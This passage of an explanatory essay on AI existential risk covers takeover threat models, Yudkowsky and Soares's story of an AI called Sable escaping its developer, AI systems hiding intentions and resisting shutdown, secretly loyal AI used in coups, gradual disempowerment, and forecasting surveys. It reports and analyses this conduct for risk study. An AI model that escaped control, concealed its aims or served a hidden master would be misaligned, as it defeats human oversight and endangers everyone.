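Vermeer does not think the findings justify shutting AI development down. He argues that people care a great deal about the benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve surveillance for pandemics and fund research on AI safety. The first three would help whether or not AI was involved.

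### How an adversary changes the odds

A pandemic runs out of people to infect, and a war stops when one side surrenders or the weapons are gone. The survivors can then start to rebuild. A capable AI system with hostile aims might instead keep searching for them, destroy what they rebuilt, and try something else whenever a method failed. The argument that this makes extinction much more likely has four premises:

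1. An AI system acquires aims that human survival gets in the way of.
2. It becomes powerful enough that people can no longer stop it.
3. It can maintain itself, and the industry it relies on, without people.
4. It keeps its aims and its power for as long as it takes to reach the last survivors.

If all four hold, dispersal offers much less protection. Rodriguez's reassuring estimates treated the fates of separate groups as largely independent, but a single adversary would threaten every group and could attack them over many years. If 800 isolated groups survived a disaster, and an AI had a 5% chance each year of finding and destroying any given group, about five groups would be left after a century. After two centuries, the chance that any remained would be about 3%. Survivors could improve those odds by founding new groups, but they would have to found them faster than they lost the old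 ones.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) mainly objects to the RAND study on the grounds that the second premise does not require mass killing. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 when German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. An AI might likewise take control with a limited show of force, or with propaganda and hired helpers, and then have unlimited time to bring about extinction by any means. On this view, RAND's test was too demanding because it asked how an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist.

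The Dutch example is helpful, but it supports arguments on both sides. Germany had an army to occupy the country and officials to run it, and an AI would need some equivalent. The Dutch also surrendered expecting most of them to live. People who expected extermination would have less to lose by fighting on, so an AI that relied on surrender would have to hide its intentions. On the other hand, outside armies freed the Netherlands five years later, whereas a worldwide takeover would leave nobody outside to intervene.

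The Observatory also objects that a system much more intelligent than people could use methods other than the three RAND examined. That is true, and it weakens any claim that extinction is impossible, but a method nobody can describe isn't evidence that extinction is possible. When a reader of the post asked for a concrete example, the replies offered only general ones, such as ordering part of a conquered population to kill the rest. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

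### Dispersal, dependence and time

Even an all-powerful AI would need a reason to kill every last person. The last few thousand people, living without electricity in places with few resources, would pose little danger to a system that controlled the rest of the planet. Hunting them down would take effort and gain the AI almost nothing, unless extinction was its goal or it expected them to become a threat again. The more secure its control, the less reason it would have to kill people, and it might instead leave them alive but powerless.

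An AI system could kill even survivors who were hard to find, without hunting them down, if its own activities made the Earth uninhabitable. It would have no particular reason to preserve the climate or the food supply.

The third premise is the most clearly false today. AI runs on chips that people make in a few extremely complicated factories, with power from grids that people repair. RAND wrote that in the pandemic scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, so an AI that killed its maintainers too early would also destroy itself. The mining, refining, shipping and replacement of worn parts would also have to continue, and a general ability to write software or plan would not be enough to do any of that work.

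This protection could be temporary. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots already in use might one day be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings and that existing safety practices will help. But companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate mines, ports and factories. If they succeed, they will remove this protection, so a hostile AI could wait for that to happen rather than do it itself.

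If the system waited, people would have more time to notice. Both the chemical and the biological scenarios involve long preparations that leave physical traces, and people could disconnect a system they had caught. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for planning such responses in advance. How much time people would have depends on how well the system hid its intentions and on whether they could still switch it off without serious disruption, which gets harder as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on it.

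Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could cause such a disaster: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It cites the judgement in the 2026 edition of the international report by Bengio and colleagues that current systems could not make humanity lose control, but also notes that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Those incidents are evidence about evading oversight, but much weaker evidence about whether machines could run a power grid for a decade without human help.

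### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The most uncompromising version of the adversary argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. They mean the title literally, and by "it" they mean a superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

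Yudkowsky and Soares start from how AI is made. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its aims by hand, and any drives that emerge may have little to do with what they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so gave humans a taste for sweetness. That taste was a good enough guide to energy in the environment where it evolved, but once people had more options, they invented sweeteners without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have far more options than we do.

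Whatever such a system ended up pursuing, they argue, keeping people healthy and free would almost certainly not be the most efficient way to get it. The system would have other uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and it might also try to stop them from building a rival. Either would lead to extinction even if the system did not hate humanity, which conflicts directly with RAND's requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective.

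Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict how AI would kill everyone. Someone playing a top chess program can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. They do give an illustrative story, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and releases a disease that leaves the world short of workers. People turn to AI and robots to fill the gaps, and Sable gets rid of humanity only once it no longer needs people. In principle, this answers the objection that an AI would need people to maintain it, since people build the replacement workforce themselves.

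The chess comparison is less persuasive than it looks because chess players start with the same pieces, while humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. A big enough head start can make up for a great difference in skill. Superior intelligence might overcome that advantage, but people disagree about how quickly it could do so and against how much resistance.

Much of the book's pessimism comes from its claim that humanity will get only one try. Engineers can test their safety methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because a failure at that point would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues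 at their institute, contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances while keeping access to existing, safe applications.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, challenged the claim that humanity gets only one try in her 2025 review, *More Was Possible*. She argued that it relies on a sudden jump from systems that are plainly too weak to defeat everybody to one that can. Yudkowsky used to argue at length that AI would make such a jump by rapidly improving itself, but the book does little to establish this. If progress is more gradual, there will be many systems in between, and researchers could study how they go wrong. Some failures would be serious enough to alarm governments without being fatal. Researchers could also use slightly less capable AI to watch or restrain the most advanced system.

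Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that gradual progress still reaches a point at which AI could win, and that whatever people have learned by then must work on the first system past it. He is right that there must be a first such system. But what people know by then depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one, and gradual progress would make the two very similar. Collier's objection therefore undermines the book's near-certainty more than its warning. Gradual progress gives people evidence, but they could still ignore it, or a system could behave well until it was safe for it to stop.

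### Evidence for one step at a time

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to keep these claims apart. They set out an illustrative sequence for the kind of extinction that begins with a catastrophe:

1. AI starts or assists a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. A catastrophe strikes civilisation as a whole.
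6. Efforts to survive or recover fail.
7. Humanity goes extinct, or suffers some other existential catastrophe.

Some of these steps might happen together, and a disaster might begin partway through the list. But each transition needs its own evidence because the barriers differ. Laboratory controls and company safeguards matter near the top of the list, while food stocks, remote communities and the AI's need for human workers matter towards the bottom.

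News reports mostly give evidence about the first step. ABC News reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, though such research can also lead to vaccines. The episode suggests that people will seek this kind of help from AI, and that a safeguard worked in this case. It is not evidence about whether a disease could reach every isolated community on Earth. Likewise, when an AI succeeds at mathematics or breaks into a computer network, it shows an ability that might matter early on, but this is very little evidence about the later steps.

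For extinction in particular, the same authors' notation reduces to a short formula:

P(extinction through an AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction once the catastrophe has happened. As an illustration, if the chance of catastrophe is 20% and Q is 99.9%, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.02%. If Q is 50%, the chance of extinction is 10%, or 500 times as high. Evidence that raises the chance of catastrophe to 40% only doubles the chance of extinction in both cases.

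The adversary argument is a claim about Q. RAND's findings on dispersal suggest that Q is very high for a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares put it near zero for a catastrophe in which a superintelligence has already beaten every attempt to stop it, since the abilities that got it through the fourth step would help it through the sixth. It would be a mistake to apply a high Q from the study of ordinary disasters to that case, or to apply the low Q for an unstoppable superintelligence to a terrorist who used a chatbot.

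*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosopher John Hawthorne and two co-authors, describes four ways humanity might survive. Technical obstacles might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to kill everyone, people might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to kill us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Extinction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of extinction is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. At 80% each, it is about 41%, so someone can think each safeguard will probably fail and still expect humanity to survive.

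Many people find the missing details suspicious. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the arguments "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were behaving irresponsibly, admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Some vagueness is reasonable when describing an opponent cleverer than oneself, but it is harder to excuse in claims about physical limits, which don't depend on guessing a superintelligence's plans. Researchers can study how long data centres would run without staff, how much of the chip supply chain could be automated, and how many communities could feed themselves in isolation. If machines could maintain and replace themselves without human labour, the strongest of RAND's barriers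 would no longer exist.

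## Can AI harm be existential without mass death?

Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, an AI-backed regime that ruled the whole world forever could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. RAND tested only for extinction, so it would not have counted such a regime. Researchers have described three processes that could ruin humanity's prospects while causing few deaths, at least for most of their course. AI might make a dictatorship permanent. Institutions might gradually stop depending on people, and so stop serving them. Or many moderate harms might weaken society until a shock caused it to collapse.

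### A ruler who needs nobody

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes, and most of the population to turn up for work. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person, leaving nobody to refuse an order. The head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to him. An army might test these systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and they could then seize power for him. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves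 and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

In each case the AI does what somebody wants, so the harm comes from misuse and doesn't require misalignment. But the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power, which would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take that power for itself.

In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past totalitarian states. Those states have tended to soften or fall, he wrote, because leaders die and their successors often believe less in the ideology, and because people can see that life is better in other countries. A world government would have no better-off neighbours, and Caplan thought that longer lifespans could postpone the problem of succession. He put at about 5% the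 chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand.

AI might solve the succession problem without an immortal ruler. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out that a regime could store an exact record of its goals in many places, have AI systems check the copies against each other, and replace any system whose behaviour drifted. They conclude that institutions built this way could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

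That is a very demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the yearly chance of falling to about 1 in 1.4 million. It would need to prevent nearly every cause of collapse, including quarrels within the ruling group, a change of heart among its leaders, and causes nobody has thought of. Its AI would also have to apply old instructions faithfully in circumstances their author never imagined. We can't tell from history whether this is possible, because every past regime depended on people.

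A regime that fell after 10,000 years would be a horror for hundreds of generations but would take up only 0.001% of a billion-year future. Whether it was existential would depend mostly on its lasting effects. If it had permanently settled who owned the resources of space, for example, its fall might come too late to prevent an existential catastrophe. Its subjects might not know what kind of regime they lived under, as in Greaves's secret lock-in.

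### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future even if no one plots a coup and no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another, which the researchers consider more important and easier to miss, is that these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken.

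Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the total. Companies make what people want because people have money, mostly from working. Firms that let AI make their decisions would outcompete firms that insisted on human approval. Income would go to whoever owned the machines, and companies would make what those owners wanted. Early wage growth could be misleading. In one simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete.

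States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so governments have had a reason to educate them and often to grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can therefore ignore most of its people. An AI-funded state could also use AI to detect unrest and stop it early, so citizens would no longer have revolution as a last resort.

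Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have spread throughout history, but an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could flourish even if its human followers died out.

These systems may not correct each other, because a remedy in one can add to the strain in another. If a government supports everyone whose job has disappeared, people can still buy what they need, but they depend completely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies would meanwhile have the money and the motive to lobby against limits on AI.

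Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. The paper warns that this could plausibly end in extinction.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, raised the most detailed objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes. He agrees that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would.

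If nobody earns wages, Davidson reasons, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems were paid, companies could copy them so cheaply that their wages would fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which films, news and companions AI produced. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and so small a group should find it fairly easy to agree to prevent it. The likely result is therefore extreme concentration of power, unless the AI is misaligned. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

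Defenders of the gradual argument reply that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who lives entirely on investments could be left with nothing if they lost them, while a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Culture also shapes what consumers want, so being able to pay for films and news gives them less control than it seems. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a similar example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

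The royal example also supports Davidson, because English kings lost power partly through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II fled the country. If AI systems had to win power in the same way, the result would look more like an ordinary takeover.

People also disagree about what "aligned" means. An AI that serves a ministry faithfully may serve the ministry's interests rather than those of the minister or the public. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires only this kind of alignment. Davidson's optimism depends on AI that tells people the truth and looks after their interests even when an institution would prefer otherwise. Companies and governments might not choose to build such AI, even if they knew how.

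Kulveit complained in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that readers often accept the economic part of the argument but resist what follows for states and culture, or reduce the whole argument to a story they already know. The complaint is fair, because an argument about mutual reinforcement can survive objections to each part taken separately. But this also makes the argument hard to refute, and Davidson is right to ask for a concrete account of how the most powerful people on Earth would lose out. He sketches one himself, in which about twenty AI companies compete, people come to admire whatever gives them an advantage, and those who want to hear the truth from their AI become a shrinking minority. He finds this version more convincing than he expected.

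The dispute matters less for drawing the existential line than for prevention. If a hundred people owned the world and no one else could ever regain influence, the world could lose as much of its potential as it would under the control of AI systems, depending on what those people wanted. But preventing this would mean restraining particular people and institutions as well as AI.

### Would people let it happen?

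Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the gradual scenarios leave out politics. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster while people look on, and every feedback makes the problem worse. In practice, people form opinions about a new technology and act on them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

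Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy, and the United States has mostly preferred light regulation. He expects these differences to lead societies down different paths, some of which may reverse.

His point about passivity is sound, but his examples have two weaknesses. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička admits that their direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so if AI makes human labour unnecessary, resistance has to succeed before then. Kulveit and colleagues would add that countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't, so competition could erase the differences between countries. Jedlička's argument is therefore better evidence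 that the process would be turbulent than that it would stop. Turbulence is also dangerous, because a government facing mass unrest might be tempted to stage an AI-enabled coup.

### Many small harms and a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. Decisive risk is the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a single superintelligence does something abrupt and enormous, and humanity either dies or never recovers. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

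Her model comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. In it, many AI systems cause local disturbances, which spread through particular connections, for instance from financial markets to governments. Disturbances from separate sources then amplify each other, while society becomes less able to correct itself. Beyond some threshold, even a modest disturbance can make the whole system collapse. Her figure shows partial recoveries along the way, but the trend is towards fragility.

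She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. Fake videos are so common that public debate barely functions, and criminals use household devices as entry points.

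In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People have learned to distrust what officials tell them, which makes it harder to restore order. Failures spread to hospitals and communications, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh thinks this could end in irreversible collapse.

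Many people would die in the last part of this scenario, but a death count would leave out everything before that, including the years when prevention was easiest. Chin classes both Kasirzadeh's build-up and Kulveit and colleagues' loss of human work as "gradual loss of control", but Kasirzadeh's world breaks down, while Kulveit and colleagues' could keep running smoothly and serve something other than people.

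Is this a risk from AI, or does it show that modern society is fragile? A solar storm could also cut power on three continents, and inequality and rival trade blocs can arise without AI. One way to decide is to ask how much safer the world would be without AI's contribution. Suppose a continental blackout has a 0.1% chance of causing unrecoverable collapse in a healthy society, and a 1% chance in one that AI has weakened. Then AI accounts for nine-tenths of the danger, even if a solar storm causes the blackout. If the figures were 0.9% and 1%, AI would account for only a tenth, and protecting power grids would probably do more good than spending the same money on reducing risks from AI.

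Nobody has actual numbers to put into Kasirzadeh's model. She recommends computer simulations and a network of monitoring bodies, like those that watch for systemic risk in finance, but she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. She responds to the criticism that her model is too complex by saying that the world is complex too. That is true, but the model can't yet be used to identify which combinations of harm are dangerous, so it offers little help in choosing between them.

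The step from collapse to *unrecoverable* collapse is weaker still. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a disaster could spread everywhere, but not why survivors would fail to rebuild, and most of the world's economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Her scenario therefore makes a good case for catastrophe, but to count as existential it needs a separate argument for why recovery would fail, such as exhausted fuel or lasting damage to the climate.

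### A catastrophe without a date

Ord's definition can include slow processes, although Kasirzadeh quotes him as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to the point of no return, and a gradual process can have one. For example, there may be a last year in which people could still have taken back control, even if no one notices it pass. The two views are therefore closer than Kasirzadeh suggests.

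Greaves's formula has more trouble, because it can miss a loss that happens in stages. If the future loses 3% of its remaining value each year, about 95% of it is gone after a century, but no single year's loss comes near a 50% threshold. To treat the century as one event, someone would have to decide when it began. A law that counts deaths from a single incident would not cover this process at all.

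In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, handing authority to AI is not enough to permanently disempower people. They must also lose the means to reverse it, which are real decision rights, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions able to change the arrangement. People can observe whether they still have these means, even though they cannot observe whether a loss is permanent. A society could test this by occasionally running a hospital network or a tax office without its AI. If it could no longer do so, that would be a warning, though not proof that it had lost the skill for good.

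To track the earlier stages, Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. These indicators would measure how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they could get it back or were worse off.

### Comfortable but powerless

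Suppose AI runs the world well forever. Everyone is healthy, safe and rich, but nobody can change how things are run. Is that an existential catastrophe?

Kulveit and colleagues think AI harm can be existential without mass death. They write that even if the quality of life never fell below today's level, humanity would suffer "an enormous loss of human potential" because it could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Sienicki and Sienicki agree, since a permanent loss of influence is one of their three endpoints.

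Davidson is much less troubled by the transfer of control itself. He thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that shared their interests could make better decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, draws a related distinction on a smaller scale. Following an AI's advice does not by itself disempower someone, just as letting a good doctor choose a treatment does not. People are disempowered when the advice distorts their view of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values.

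People disagree partly about how much self-government is worth. If a future run by people is worth 100, someone who thinks an equally pleasant but powerless life is worth 80% as much would see a loss of 20, well short of existential. Someone who puts it at 40% would see a loss of 60, which is existential if the threshold is losing 50% of the future's value, but not if it is 90%.

Another part is the dispute over what a good future contains. Suppose humans keep a pleasant Earth while AI systems use the rest of the reachable universe for something worthless. People who want as many good lives as possible will think nearly everything has been lost, but people content with one flourishing planet will not. If the AI systems themselves have good lives, even people who want as many good lives as possible might not mind.

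A powerless humanity might not stay comfortable. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls it unlikely that humans would survive for long once AI controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. If the systems that feed and protect people had a 1% chance per century of ceasing to do so, the good life would last 10,000 years on average, a tiny fraction of the billion years that might have been possible. People who govern themselves also face dangers, but they can respond to them. So even someone who doesn't value self-government for its own sake has a reason to fear losing it.

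The argument for comfortable disempowerment is strongest when the AI is reliably on people's side and would return control if they asked for it after hearing an honest account of the consequences. But people who can get control back are not permanently disempowered by Sienicki and Sienicki's test, so Davidson could welcome the handover without accepting the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The two sides still disagree about a world whose AI is kind, competent and impossible to remove. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on how much people's freedom to make their own mistakes is worth, and on whether anyone could know that the AI would stay kind.

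## How do probability estimates change when the line moves?

An estimate of "the risk from AI" is hard to interpret unless it comes with an outcome and a date. A forecaster might put the chance of an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity at 12%, and the chance of one that kills nearly everyone at 3%. Either number could appear in a headline as that forecaster's view of the risk.

The best evidence of how much probability estimates depend on the choice of outcome comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The results are dated, since participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

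### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The others were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Over four stages they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and revised both while working in teams.

In 2022, the organisers could not yet judge the accuracy of forecasts about 2100. For dates after 2030, they therefore rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

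The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the AI results. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The 5,000 cut-off is reasonable because it lies just below the range in which Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not. The table gives each group's median, or middle answer, for disasters caused by AI. The last two rows divide the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe.

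| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction ÷ catastrophe | Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Extinction ÷ catastrophe | AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

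The superforecasters thought AI was 5.6 times as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100 as to cause human extinction, and the experts thought it was 4 times as likely. The difference between the two groups was even bigger. The experts' estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 8 times theirs for extinction. The experts' probability that AI would wipe out humanity (3%) was higher than the superforecasters' probability that it would kill a tenth of humanity (2.13%).

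The choice of line also changed which danger ranked first. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they gave nuclear weapons only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Someone could therefore cite the same forecasters to justify working on nuclear war, if the goal is to prevent the most likely catastrophe, or on AI, if the goal is to prevent extinction.

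### What the ratio says about recovery

Nearly every extinction would involve a catastrophe first, so dividing the estimated probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives a rough probability that a catastrophe caused by AI would kill almost everyone.

P(extinction, if there is a catastrophe) ≈ P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe)

Superforecasters' estimates imply about a 1 in 6 chance that an AI catastrophe by 2100 would end in human extinction, and experts' estimates imply about 1 in 4. For a nuclear catastrophe, the superforecasters' estimates imply about 1 in 54. They evidently thought an AI catastrophe would be much harder to survive than a nuclear one, which fits the argument that an AI adversary could keep looking for survivors.

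The difference between 1 in 6 and 1 in 4 is too small to take seriously. Only about 30 AI experts answered, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median estimate of extinction risk. Even if the experts' 12% for catastrophe were exact, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk could be from 4% to 83%. Dividing one median by the other also doesn't give the typical participant's ratio. The safest reading is that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about how deadly one would be.

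The ratio also doesn't account for survivors failing to rebuild, the last step from catastrophe to unrecoverable collapse. If 50 million people survived but their descendants never regained an advanced civilisation, the tournament would have recorded a catastrophe but no extinction. The ratio is therefore only a minimum for the share of catastrophes that are existential. If superforecasters also thought that 10% of the catastrophes short of extinction would end in unrecoverable collapse, the existential share would rise from 18% to 26%.

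Participants' reasons also concerned how people might be killed or survive. Sceptics pointed to remote populations, such as the two million people of the Sahara, while one team suggested that an AI might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding.

A bloodless lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship established without mass death, would count under neither definition. A participant who thought such a dictatorship more likely than mass death could consistently give existential catastrophe a 15% chance and catastrophe only 12%. The tournament has no figure for existential catastrophe in this broader sense.

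Other forecasts have used lines in between. The institute's comparison includes forecasts from the site Metaculus of a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would reduce the population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that one would reduce it by more than 95%. The second probability is nearly half the first, a much higher ratio than in the tournament, but a 95% loss would leave about 400 million people alive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 14% chance by 2070 that AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage, and a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe.

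People who use the same definition can still give very different estimates. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%. The comparison also lists Fodor's estimate for the same outcome and date, which is 0.0005%, or 20,000 times lower.

### "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

The largest surveys of AI researchers use a line closer to Bostrom's and Ord's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each person received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

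| Cause named in the question | Median | Average | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The probability in the second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. As a group, though, they gave the narrower event a higher probability, perhaps because a named cause makes an outcome easier to picture.

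The doubling of the median exaggerates this effect. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes half. Here that share went from 47% to 51%. The averages differ by about three percentage points, a real but modest difference.

We also don't know which outcome the researchers had in mind. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that she can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents wrote in about other disasters. Journalists who report a "5% chance of extinction" leave out half of the question. The 5% also can't be compared directly with the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, who estimated the chance that nearly everyone would be dead by 2100.

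### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, set the line lower. Between May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median AI expert put the chance at 62%, while superforecasters put it at 70% and the general public at 35%. Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

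The panel then considered an AI catastrophe as the tournament defined it, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. But the institute asked for separate forecasts for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
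|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 panel, experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Raising the threshold from 50 deaths or $100 billion to a tenth of humanity cuts the experts' estimate for 2050 from 62% to between 1% and 5%. It also seems to reverse which group gives the higher estimate. Superforecasters in 2026 thought the smaller event slightly more likely than the experts did, but those in 2022 thought the larger disasters much less likely. Superforecasters therefore seem sceptical only about the most extreme harms from AI.

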